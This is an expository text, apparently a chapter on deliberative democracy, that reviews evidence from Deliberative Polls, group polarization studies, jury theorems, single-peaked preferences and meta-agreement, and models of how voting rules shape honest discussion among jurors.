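At midday, everyone had read about tax sharing, but only half had discussed it. Farrar and colleagues measured opinion on an index from −1 to 1, where higher numbers meant a stronger preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over leaving each town in control of its own taxes. The people who had discussed tax sharing had moved up by 0.313 since their first interview. Those who had spent the morning discussing the airport had barely moved (−0.012). By the end of the weekend, after this second group had also discussed tax sharing, they had moved up by 0.318.

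Knowledge of tax sharing also rose more among participants who had discussed it. By midday, their share of correct answers to factual questions on the topic had risen by 40 percentage points, compared with 6 points among the rest.

The airport results were much weaker. Those who discussed the airport in the morning moved by 0.168 against expansion and the others by 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already heard most of the arguments. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles about expanding the airport and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Other Deliberative Polls have tended to find smaller changes on familiar issues. This makes the large shifts on immigration in Dallas more surprising, since few issues had received more attention. Fishkin and colleagues would say, though, that most partisans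 had heard only half the arguments.

A citizens' jury in Australia seems to point the other way. Its members considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Queensland rainforest. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) report in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than while they were formally discussing it. Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that much of deliberation may happen inside people's heads, as they imagine and weigh other points of view, and that deliberative democrats have put too much emphasis on talk.

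The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Each session in New Haven combined a small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and Farrar and colleagues couldn't separate their effects. The participants, like the jurors in Queensland, may have learned most of what changed their minds from the experts. The jury also had its information phase first. People new to a subject have more to learn on the first day than on the last, whatever they do on those days, so the order may account for part of the difference, though one small jury isn't enough evidence to tell.

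The New Haven experiment shows that sending people a balanced leaflet can have almost no effect. Participants who had read about tax sharing but not discussed it barely changed their views, even though they had agreed to spend a weekend on the subject. People who expect to meet strangers and question an expert have a reason to pay attention that people who only receive a leaflet don't have.

### Changes that don't show

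These results are at odds with everyday experience, in which people argue about politics for years and hardly anyone admits to changing their mind. The political theorist Gerry Mackie addressed this puzzle in *Does Democratic Deliberation Change Minds?* (2006), arguing that a person's attitudes support one another in a network, so an argument strong enough to overturn an isolated belief may fail when related beliefs support it.

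Mackie thought that discussion changes more minds than observers can see, because the effects of persuasion are typically delayed or indirect. A tenant might oppose the lift because he thinks it will break down, distrusts the firm that would install it, and believes that the treasurer exaggerates. If a neighbour shows him that lifts of this kind rarely break down and he still opposes it, anyone watching would conclude that the argument had failed. But he now has one reason fewer, and if the association changes firms the following year, he may come to support the lift without remembering what his neighbour told him.

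If he is right, a survey taken on the last day of a discussion would miss much of its effect. Deliberative Polls provide more direct evidence against the sceptics, since their last-day surveys show a great deal of change. Everyday arguments usually come one at a time, months apart, but participants in these polls hear many in a short time, which may be enough to shift several connected beliefs together.

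Mackie's account is hard to test, because a discussion whose effects are still hidden looks the same as one that changed nothing. The only way to tell them apart is to keep surveying the participants and a control group for long enough. The follow-up to America in One Room did this and found that the changes in policy opinions had faded, but a difference had appeared in how the two groups voted. The difference in votes fits Mackie's account well, but the fading suggests that a network of attitudes can also undo a change in one belief.

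### When like-minded people talk

A change of mind needn't be an improvement. Elster feared that members of a group would follow the majority and that discussion would replace their separate errors with a shared one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more specific prediction, which he called the law of group polarization. After discussion, a group tends to move further in the direction in which its members already leaned. (Polarization here refers to what happens within one group, whereas in Dallas it meant the gap between two parties.)

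Sunstein gives two causes. One is an unbalanced pool of arguments. Suppose that six tenants who lean towards the boiler meet without the others. Each knows one argument for the boiler that the rest have missed, and they all know the same single argument for the roof. After an hour, everyone knows six arguments for the boiler and still only one for the roof, because nobody who wanted the roof was there to add more. We would expect the tenants to grow more confident, even though none of them has reasoned badly.

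The other cause is social comparison, in which people adjust their opinions to stay in good standing with the group. A tenant who considered himself a firm supporter of the boiler may discover that the others support it more strongly, and become more supportive to match them.

David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested the prediction in Colorado and published the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They divided about sixty people into groups of about six, each drawn entirely from either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a collective position on each. Participants also gave their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussions. On all three issues, the people from Boulder became more liberal and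 the people from Colorado Springs more conservative, and members of the same group became more alike. Since the final answers were anonymous, the participants had apparently changed their real opinions and were not just keeping quiet about their disagreements.

A deliberative democrat can object that this wasn't deliberation, because List's definition requires balanced discussion and a group of six Boulder liberals isn't balanced. The objection is fair, but it would be empty if people used it to exclude every discussion that turned out badly. To avoid that, deliberative democrats need to say in advance which arrangements they expect to prevent group polarization, and then test whether those arrangements work.

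Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, carried out such a check on 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each issue that each group discussed as a separate case gave them 2,601 cases. They placed all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three quantities for each case:

- Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions, which measures how widely they are spread. It is positive if the members became more alike.
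- Polarization is the distance that the group's average moved towards the end of the scale it was already nearer to. If the average went from 0.60 to 0.65, polarization is 0.05, and if it went from 0.60 to 0.55, polarization is −0.05.
- Domination is the distance that the group's average moved towards the original average of its socially advantaged members. Luskin and colleagues calculated it separately for men, for the better educated and for the better off, and then for all three advantages combined.

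If social pressure caused most changes of opinion, all three quantities should usually be positive and fairly large. If people mainly weighed arguments, the quantities should be positive in about half the cases and average close to zero.

| | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

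All the average changes are tiny. If five people in a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle, the change would be larger than the average for polarization. Groups became slightly more alike and, on the whole, a little more moderate, whereas the groups in Colorado became more extreme.

The average participant's answer moved by about a fifth of the scale, so the small averages aren't due to people sticking to their opinions. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people rarely answer the same question exactly the same way twice. Noise would also favour neither polarization nor moderation, so the test is better evidence that social pressure was weak than that participants were weighing arguments.

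Luskin and colleagues think that three features of the design explain the difference from other discussions. Participants don't have to reach a collective decision, they don't announce which policy they favour, and they sit in randomly assigned groups, where they are likely to meet people who disagree with them. In Colorado, people sat with others from their own city and tried to agree. The two studies differ in all three features, as well as in the briefing and the moderators, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Luskin and colleagues accept that some other deliberative designs do produce strong distortions. Their results therefore give little reason to expect that distortions will be avoided by a citizens' jury that has to agree on a recommendation, or by the tenants, who talk in the open and can all guess how their neighbours will vote. Fishkin was one of the researchers in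 this study, as he was in New Haven and Dallas, so much of the best evidence about Deliberative Polls comes from people who run them.

### Whose speech sounds reasonable

The measure of domination was meant to address a worry that feminist critics had raised in the 1990s. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that calls for deliberation tend in practice to be calls for speech that is calm, moderate and framed in terms of the common good. Some people have had more practice at speaking this way, and listeners take some people more seriously whatever they say. She drew on research about American juries, in which men and jurors of higher status tended to talk more and were more likely to become foreman. If privileged people sound reasonable and everyone else sounds upset, a rule that only reasons count will appear neutral but favour the privileged.

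Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their stories in their own way without having to present them as contributions to a shared goal. In a related argument, the philosopher Iris Marion Young claimed that theorists of deliberation had mistaken the habits of parliaments and courtrooms for universal standards of reason. She wanted them to recognize greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument.

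At the tenants' meeting, the treasurer has figures about heating bills and is used to presenting them. The woman on the top floor is angry because her ceiling is leaking into a bucket. If the chair asks her to calm down and stick to the issue, the other tenants may not hear the most important thing anyone there has to say about the roof.

Deliberative democrats have largely accepted this point, and List's definition counts people's stories about their own experience as part of a substantive discussion. But even when the rule allows such stories, listeners can still find the treasurer more convincing because he is the treasurer.

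Luskin and colleagues' figures suggest that this problem is smaller in Deliberative Polls than Sanders would have predicted. On average, advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further. But this measure tracks where opinions ended up, so it would miss a meeting in which the men did most of the talking and argued for what most of the women already thought. It is also not very informative when advantaged and disadvantaged members start with nearly the same average, because a trivial difference then determines whether any movement counts as domination or its opposite. And it covers only the questions that the organizers put in the survey, so if a woman's main complaint was not among them, the measure would not show that the group had ignored it.

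The critics' point applies most clearly to people who aren't in the room. Participants in America in One Room discussed what should happen to undocumented immigrants, but the sample consisted of registered voters and so included none. Many participants described the circumstances of undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Opinion moved in the immigrants' favour, but they still had to rely on others to speak for them.

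### Better judges who make a worse jury

Condorcet's jury theorem raises a different difficulty, even if everyone speaks and listens equally well. List observed that discussion can make voters more reliable but less independent. Most real discussions leave people somewhere between full independence and everyone copying one neighbour.

Suppose again that the tenants are judging whether the boiler will survive the winter, and that without discussion each has an independent 60% chance of being right. If they talk first, the discussion has an 80% chance of going well because the evidence raised is sound, and each tenant then has an 80% chance of being right. It has a 20% chance of going badly, perhaps because the engineer tested the wrong boiler, and each tenant's chance is then only 30%. Once they have heard the evidence, they make up their own minds. Discussion therefore raises each tenant's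 overall chance of being right from 60% to 70%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

Without discussion, a majority of the eleven tenants is right 75% of the time. With discussion, the majority is right 99% of the time if the discussion goes well and 8% of the time if it goes badly. That is about 81% overall, so the tenants should talk.

With 101 tenants, discussion makes the association as a whole a much worse judge, even though it makes each tenant a better one. Without discussion, the majority is right about 98% of the time. With discussion, it is almost certain to be right if the evidence is sound and almost certain to be wrong if it isn't, so it is right about 80% of the time. On these figures, discussion stops improving the majority's decisions at a little under twenty voters.

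Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why in their work on jury theorems. When voters share evidence, or anything else that influences their judgment, their votes are independent only once those common causes are held fixed. Adding voters removes the errors they make separately, but not an error in what they share. The majority's chance of being right therefore rises towards the chance that the shared circumstances aren't misleading, which is 80% in the example, rather than certainty.

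Some critics have concluded citizens shouldn't talk to one another before they vote. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, cites Condorcet and the Queensland jury to support giving jurors balanced arguments and evidence while discouraging them from communicating. On this view, discussion can magnify the effect of a flawed argument that would otherwise have misled only a few people.

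The recommendation depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that silent jurors would be independent. They would still have read the same briefing and heard the same experts, and many would already have followed the same news. In Aldham, a leaflet led voters to the same mistake without a meeting. The second assumption is that people learn as much without discussion. In New Haven, participants who only read about tax sharing learned far less about it than those who also spent a morning discussing it and questioning experts. If each silent juror's chance of being right stays below 50%, independence makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

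A Deliberative Poll partly achieves both benefits. In Dallas, about 40 small groups discussed each topic separately, so a persuasive person with a bad argument could mislead one group without reaching most of the others. But all the groups had the same briefing materials, so any error the advisory committee missed would have reached them all.

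## How discussion can make majority votes consistent

Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. When people simply want different things, discussion may still help a vote by preventing majority cycles like the tenants' cycle over the boiler, the roof and the lift. Miller, and later Dryzek and List, argued that discussion can do this even if nobody adopts anyone else's favourite. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) were the first to test the idea on real preferences, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*.

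Suppose three voters have to choose a source of electricity, and start with these rankings.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Coal | Gas | Wind |
| Voter 2 | Gas | Wind | Coal |
| Voter 3 | Wind | Coal | Gas |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer coal to gas, voters 1 and 2 prefer gas to wind, and voters 2 and 3 prefer wind to coal. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner.

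The voters then talk and learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is between them on both counts. They agree that the question is how much to pay for cleaner power, though they still disagree about the answer. Voter 3 notices that she put wind first because it is clean, yet ranked coal, the dirtiest option, above gas, so she moves gas up to second place. Voters 2 and 3 now prefer gas to coal, and voters 1 and 2 still prefer gas to wind. Gas therefore beats both rivals, although nobody has changed their first choice.

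### Why the middle option wins

The voters' preferences are now single-peaked. This means that the options can be lined up, here as coal, gas, wind, so that on each side of their favourite, everyone likes an option less the further away it is. Voter 2, who likes gas best, could rank coal and wind either way because they lie on opposite sides of gas. Any one person's ranking fits a line-up from their best option to their worst, but the condition is demanding because the same line-up has to fit everyone.

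The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who stands in the middle when the voters line up by their favourites. Any option to the right of her favourite loses to it, because she and everyone to her left form a majority, and the option is further from what they want. The same argument works for options on the left.

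Black's result is about votes between pairs of options, and other voting rules can pick a different winner. Suppose that 48 voters like coal best, 5 like gas and 47 like wind, and that all of them fit the line-up. Gas beats coal by 52 to 48 and wind by 53 to 47. But if each person votes only for their favorite, coal wins with 48 votes. The example also shows that, as List notes, preferences can be both single-peaked and polarized.

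Single-peaked preferences also offer some protection against strategic voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that under a rule that picks the median favourite, nobody can gain by lying if every ballot has to fit the line-up. A supporter of coal is already counted on coal's side of the median, so exaggerating achieves nothing. But without that restriction on ballots, voter 3 could submit her old ranking, which doesn't fit the line-up. That would bring back the cycle, and she would get wind if the chair put coal against gas first and then the winner against wind.

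### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

List calls what the three voters reached a meta-agreement, which is agreement on what a dispute is about without agreement on what to choose. In his account, discussion produces it in three steps:

1. People identify a common issue dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and cleanliness.
2. They agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each person picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by how far they lie from it on either side.

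List and colleagues add that people may go through these steps without being aware of it, or even without talking, if they think about the same facts and reach the same view of the options.

A large group will hardly ever fit a line-up perfectly. The fraction S = m/n measures how close it comes, where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit one line-up. For the three voters, S is 2/3 before the discussion and 1 after it.

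With three options, S is at least 2/3 unless some people rank options as equal. A strict ranking fails to fit a line-up of three only if it puts the middle option last. At least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of voters, so a line-up with that option in the middle fits everyone else. With k options, the lowest possible value of S is 2^(k−1)/k!, which is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five. A cycle can still occur when S is below 1, but it becomes less likely as S rises.

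### Thirteen issues before and after discussion

List and colleagues used rankings from nine Deliberative Polls. Texas electricity companies had commissioned six of them, in which participants ranked ways of meeting demand, such as conservation, renewables and new fossil-fuel plants. In three of the six, participants also ranked broader goals such as low cost and a clean environment. The other three polls concerned the airport and tax sharing in New Haven, Australia's head of state, and the British monarchy. The researchers used their own judgment to sort the issues by salience, meaning how much attention the public had already given them.

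| Issue | Salience | Options | S before | S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, SWEPCO | Low | 4 | 0.405 | 0.556 | 0.151 |
| Electricity policies, CPL | Low | 4 | 0.389 | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| Electricity policies, WTU | Low | 4 | 0.374 | 0.496 | 0.122 |
| Electricity policies, Entergy | Low | 4 | 0.640 | 0.691 | 0.051 |
| Electricity policies, HL&P | Low | 4 | 0.521 | 0.677 | 0.156 |
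| Electricity policies, SPS | Low | 4 | 0.559 | 0.649 | 0.090 |
| Tax sharing, New Haven | Low | 4 | 0.515 | 0.803 | 0.288 |
| Electricity goals, SWEPCO | Moderate | 5 | 0.237 | 0.362 | 0.125 |
| Electricity goals, CPL | Moderate | 4 | 0.444 | 0.579 | 0.135 |
| Electricity goals, WTU | Moderate | 5 | 0.243 | 0.330 | 0.087 |
| Airport, New Haven | High | 3 | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.038 |
| Australian head of state | High | 3 | 0.828 | 0.776 | −0.052 |
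| British monarchy | High | 3 | 0.651 | 0.647 | −0.004 |

S rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.141 on the low-salience issues and 0.116 on the moderate-salience issues, but fell by 0.006 on the three high-salience issues. The high-salience issues also had the fewest options, which left S less room to rise, but the pattern remained when List and colleagues adjusted for this.

The largest rise was on tax sharing. Its four options were easy to put in order: full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and compulsory sharing.

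The participants didn't become more consistent by coming to want the same thing. List and colleagues measured agreement as the chance that two randomly picked people have the same favourite, if the same person can be picked twice. Agreement fell on nine of the thirteen issues, and by 0.046 on average. On electricity policies in the SWEPCO poll, it fell from 0.519 to 0.369, while S rose.

Some of the rise in S may have happened simply because participants made up their minds. People who rank several options as equal often fail to fit any line-up, so S can rise when they break those ties. Only 149 of the 232 SWEPCO participants had a single favourite policy before the discussion, compared with 224 afterwards. That is an increase of 75, while the number who fitted the best line-up rose by 35. Breaking ties can't account for much of the change on tax sharing, where the number with a favourite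 rose from 120 to 130 of the 132 participants and the number who fitted rose from 68 to 106.

On all thirteen issues, some option already beat or tied with every other before anyone had met, so none of these discussions produced a majority winner where there had been none. On eight of the issues, though, discussion changed which option won. In Australia, the winner changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. Among 227 people who had answered the first survey but did not attend the event, the directly elected president remained the majority's choice.

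### Learning or copying

People's rankings could also come to fit a common line-up through copying. Politicians and activists have often already arranged the options from left to right, and a voter who copies the ranking of a party she likes will fit that arrangement without thinking about it. The economist Jonathan Aldred raised this possibility, and List and colleagues agree that it would make the result much less impressive.

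They tested it on ten of the issues by splitting the participants into those who answered more factual questions correctly at the end and those who answered fewer. They used final scores because people who started with high scores had little room to show what they had learned, but they report essentially the same results using the gain in score. S rose by an average of 0.147 in the better-informed half and 0.052 in the other, and it rose more in the better-informed half on every issue.

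The split between the better and less informed also helps to explain why S barely moved on the high-salience issues. It rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest. In Australia, the line-up that fitted most people had the directly elected president in the middle before the weekend and the president appointed by parliament in the middle afterwards. Many of the less informed still had rankings that fitted the old line-up, so they no longer counted towards S.

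This is evidence against mindless copying, but it doesn't rule out copying. People who know more about an issue often also know more about where the parties stand, so they are better able to copy. The New Haven experiment narrows the possibilities a little, because most of the rise on tax sharing came while people were discussing that topic and questioning experts about it, though they may still have taken the line-up from the experts.

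### Disputes that don't fit on one line

Aldred also objected that many issues can't be reduced to one dimension, and that agreeing on a dimension may not be enough. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, discuss two of his examples. People could agree that hair colour is what matters without being able to order colours from left to right. They could also agree that length matters, yet some might still prefer very long and very short hair to anything in between. Ottonelli and Porello reply that such people care about something else, such as looking cool. They accept that anyone who completes all three of List's steps will have single-peaked preferences, but think the steps demand far more than they seem to.

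If the three voters had agreed only that cleanliness matters, they would all have ranked wind first, gas second and coal last. For people to disagree along a common line, they have to accept two values as its opposite ends, and the order of the options by one value must be the exact reverse of their order by the other. If wind became cheaper than gas, Voter 1, who cares about cost, would rank gas last and no longer fit the line from coal through gas to wind. The three rankings would happen to fit a different line, with wind in the middle, because nobody would rank wind last. The majority vote would still be consistent, without the voters having to agree on what the dispute was about.

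People must also agree about the facts that determine where each option lies. Ottonelli and Porello point out that many political arguments are about these facts, since people who share a goal often disagree about which policy would achieve it. People may also use the same word for different goals. Feminists and liberals of several kinds, for example, have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while holding different views of what an equal society would be like. In such cases, it may be easier to agree on a policy than on what the choice is about, so Ottonelli and Porello doubt that meta-agreement leaves more room for pluralism than ordinary agreement does.

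They are also uneasy about calling people irrational if their rankings don't fit a dimension. We can only tell whether somebody has accepted a dimension by looking at how they rank the options. Voter 3, who seemed confused when she put coal above gas, may have wanted to protect miners' jobs and come under pressure to drop a reason that the other two hadn't thought of.

These criticisms weaken the explanation more than they weaken the measurements. S measures only how rankings fit together, so the polls can't show whether participants understood the options in the same way. But a rise in S makes cycles less likely regardless of why S rose.

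List also replies that a group can avoid cycles without a common dimension. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that majority preferences cannot cycle if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. This assumes strict rankings and an odd number of voters. In the voters' original cycle, each option came first once, in the middle once and last once. If everyone in a town either loved wind farms or hated them, so that nobody ranked wind in the middle, the town could not have a cycle over coal, gas and wind. List concedes that it is harder to see how discussion would produce such a pattern than how it would lead people to a common dimension.

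### Minor issues and rare cycles

William Riker, who thought that results like Arrow's undermined the idea of a popular will, accepted part of this argument. He wrote in 1982 that if discussion and education gave voters a common view of the political dimension, their majority preferences would be consistent. But he expected this to happen only on "issues of minor importance".

The table seems to partly support him. S rose on every issue that had received little or moderate attention, but of the three high-salience issues it rose only on the airport, and only slightly. List and colleagues answer that an issue can be important without being salient. Few Texans had thought about how their utilities should generate power, but the decision mattered to all of them. They add that once an important issue attracts attention, public debate should bring preferences closer to single-peaked, as the polls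 did. Their evidence for this is weak. Before the polls, S averaged 0.751 on the high-salience issues and 0.486 on the low-salience ones, but S can't fall as low when there are only three options. Adjusted for the number of options, the averages were 0.268 and 0.229.

Work by Gerry Mackie, the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and others challenges Riker in a different way, suggesting that cycles may be rare with or without discussion. High estimates of the risk usually assume that every possible ranking is equally likely, which makes each contest between two options a coin toss. List explains that even a slight departure from this assumption can make cycles vanish in a large electorate. Suppose each of a million voters has a 51% chance of preferring gas to coal, and the same chance of preferring gas to wind. On average, gas would win each contest by about 20,000 votes, and chance would typically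 shift that margin by only about 1,000. Other departures would make cycles more likely, but List considers them more contrived.

List and colleagues say that researchers do not yet generally accept that cycles are rare. If they are, Riker's case against democracy is much weaker, but so is the case for discussion as a cure for cycles. Discussion could still help people see what they disagree about and give the majority's choice a clearer meaning as the middle position on a line that voters recognize.

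### Simulated discussions

Researchers have also used computer simulations to study discussions that would be hard to arrange with real people. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found that simulated discussion tends to bring preferences closer to being single-plateaued, a version of single-peaked that allows tied favourites. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them.

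*Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, describes a model in which each participant starts with a random ranking of three options, possibly with ties. The participants take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking r that minimises w × d(speaker, r)² + (1 − w) × d(listener, r)², where w is the weight the listener gives the speaker and d is the distance between two rankings. In one version, a reversed pair adds 2 to the distance, and a pair that only one of the rankings treats as tied adds 1.

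Suppose a listener ranks coal above gas and gas above wind, and she hears from a speaker who differs only in ranking gas above coal. If she gives the speaker half the weight, her current ranking has a score of 0.5 × 4 = 2, while a tie between coal and gas has a score of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. She adopts the tie because it has the lower score. With only a fifth of the weight on the speaker, her current ranking scores 0.8 and the tie scores 1, so she keeps her ranking.

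In this model, the first speaker has a large advantage. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final majority ranking as anyone else's in 35% to 37% of runs. For participants who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight, the figure was about 8%. Rafiee Rad and colleagues also found that when the first speaker was influential, the group's preferences often moved closer to being single-plateaued. Some of the simulated groups may therefore have become more consistent because everyone moved towards whoever happened to speak first.

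Participants in the model usually reach consensus or near-consensus within three rounds, whereas real participants in the Deliberative Polls agreed less about their favourites after discussion than before. A Deliberative Poll also divides people into many small groups, so no one person speaks first to everybody.

In the master's thesis *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) replicated some of Rafiee Rad and Roy's results but objected that their model doesn't capture meta-agreement. In Sahrani's own model, voters revise both their policy opinions and their beliefs about where each candidate stands, giving more weight to people they trust. After Sahrani calibrated the model with data from America in One Room and extended it to include meta-agreement, simulated discussion reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to single-peaked. The model didn't match the real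 changes of opinion best when trust was based on how much people knew. Sahrani takes this as a sign that well-informed people aren't necessarily persuasive. If so, a group might agree on how the candidates line up but put some of them in the wrong place.

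## How voting affects the discussion around it

In all the models of discussion so far, the vote comes afterwards and has no effect on what people say. In practice, people usually know that a vote is coming, how many votes a proposal needs, and whether anyone will see how they vote. Knowing this can affect what they admit, how long they listen and what they bother to find out.

The count itself can only register preferences, because an aggregation rule is a function that combines them without changing anyone's mind. But a vote is also an institution, with a date, a campaign, sometimes a few straw polls, and a published result. Any of these may lead people to reconsider their preferences, or give them a reason to hide what they know.

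### Twelve jurors who must agree

When a jury must be unanimous, a single doubter can block a conviction. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that this rule can still fail to protect innocent defendants when jurors think about when their votes matter.

Suppose twelve jurors start from even odds that a defendant is guilty. Each forms a private impression that has an independent 70% chance of being right. The jurors don't talk to each other, and they all want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. The defendant goes free unless all twelve vote to convict. If they vote according to their impressions, they will convict an innocent defendant less than once in a million trials, but they will convict a guilty one only 1.4% of the time.

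A juror whose impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote to convict. If they vote according to their impressions, eleven impressions point to guilt and only hers points to innocence. Each impression of guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, and hers divides them by 7/3, so the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own impression.

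If all the jurors reasoned like this, they would convict everybody, and a unanimous vote would no longer be evidence of anything. Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore looked for an equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In this example, jurors with an impression of guilt always vote to convict, and jurors with an impression of innocence do so with some probability s. Those in the second group must be indifferent between their two votes, which requires

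0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)¹¹ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)¹¹.

The solution is s ≈ 0.82, so jurors who think the defendant is innocent still vote to convict about four times in five. The jury then convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones.

If seven votes were enough to convict, a juror's vote would matter only when exactly six of the others had voted to convict. An impression of innocence would then leave the evidence evenly balanced, and an impression of guilt would make it favour guilt, so she could vote according to her own impression. This jury would convict 4% of innocent defendants and acquit 12% of guilty ones, both lower rates than under unanimity. Enlarging the unanimous jury doesn't reduce wrongful convictions, since it convicts 19% of innocent defendants with six jurors and 21% with twelve, and the figure approaches 23% as the jury grows.

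The comparison changes if the jurors want to convict only when they are at least 90% sure. Unanimity then protects the innocent slightly better than a rule requiring eight votes, convicting 0.5% of innocent defendants rather than 0.9%. But it also acquits 86% of guilty defendants rather than 28%.

People sometimes vote this way in the laboratory. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of three or six people a task with the same structure. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule did, contrary to the theory's prediction for whole groups.

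The twelve jurors can also solve this problem easily by talking. They all want the same verdict on the same evidence, so none of them has a reason to lie. If each reports an honest impression in a straw poll, they will all draw the same conclusion and vote alike, and it won't matter how many votes the rule requires.

### When honesty depends on the rule

Jurors may disagree about how much doubt is reasonable. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) studied how such disagreement affects discussion, using a jury of three. A cautious juror will convict only if all three jurors' impressions point to guilt, while a strict juror will convict if at least one does. Suppose each impression is right 70% of the time, and each juror thinks each of the others is equally likely to be cautious or strict. Before the real vote, everyone reports their impression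 in a straw poll.

Under unanimity, a strict juror whose own impression points to innocence has a reason to falsely report guilt. Her report changes the verdict only if the other two both report guilt and at least one of them is cautious. She wants a conviction in that case, because two of the three impressions point to guilt, but a cautious juror will agree to it only if she reports guilt as well. If the other two report innocence, she can still vote to acquit, and one vote is enough to block a conviction. On these figures, lying helps her about 16% of the time and never hurts.

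Under majority rule, she can't undo the damage from a lie as easily. About 5% of the time, the others are both cautious and both have impressions of guilt, and lying still gets her a conviction she wants. But about 9% of the time, they are both strict and both have impressions of innocence. Her false report then persuades them to convict a defendant she would acquit, and they outvote her, so she does better to tell the truth. A cautious juror who is tempted to conceal an impression of guilt faces the same risks in reverse.

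However, majority rule doesn't guarantee honesty. With these impressions, every juror has a reason to be truthful only if the chance that another juror is cautious is between about 43% and 57%. Outside that range, either the strict or the cautious jurors gain by lying.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved more generally that unanimity can support completely honest discussion only if everyone knows that all the members would always agree once they had the same information. In that case every other voting rule can support honesty too. They argue that people also need to be unsure of one another's biases. The strict juror tells the truth under majority rule only because the other two might be strict as well, and she would lie if she knew that they were both cautious.

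Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to reveal their biases before a discussion would give them less reason to share what they know. This is awkward for deliberative democrats, because asking people to declare their interests first seems fair, and Mansbridge thinks that people can't settle a real conflict fairly unless they can say openly what is good for them. It may therefore be hard to get people to be open about both their interests and their evidence at the same meeting.

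The result depends on nobody being able to check what a speaker says. When Mathis (2011) extended the model to let people produce evidence that others can verify, the ranking reversed, and unanimity did best at getting people to share information. Others can verify the engineer's report on the tenants' boiler, but not a juror's impression that a witness was nervous.

People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity, sometimes with common interests and sometimes with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different results, much as theory predicted. When the groups could talk first, these differences shrank and decisions improved under all three rules. Participants mostly revealed their private information,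 even when they had reasons not to. This suggests that a voting rule with bad incentives need not ruin a discussion, though strangers with small sums at stake may find honesty easier than politicians do.

### Juries that vote first

Unanimity also has the advantage of prolonging discussion, because a jury that needs all twelve votes has to deal with every objection, while a majority that already has enough votes can stop listening. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues modelled a committee that keeps gathering information until enough members vote for one option. In their model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and impatient members can more easily cut deliberation short under simple majority rule.

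The psychologists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington observed something similar in a study reported in their book *Inside the Jury* (1983). They formed 69 mock juries from people in Massachusetts jury pools and showed them all the same filmed re-enactment of a murder trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar after a quarrel and claimed self-defence. Depending on the jury, a verdict required twelve, ten or eight of the twelve votes. The lawyer Stephen Saltzburg reproduces their results in a review of the book, *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985).

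| Votes needed | Average deliberation | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 138 minutes | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 of 12 | 103 minutes | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 of 12 | 75 minutes | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |

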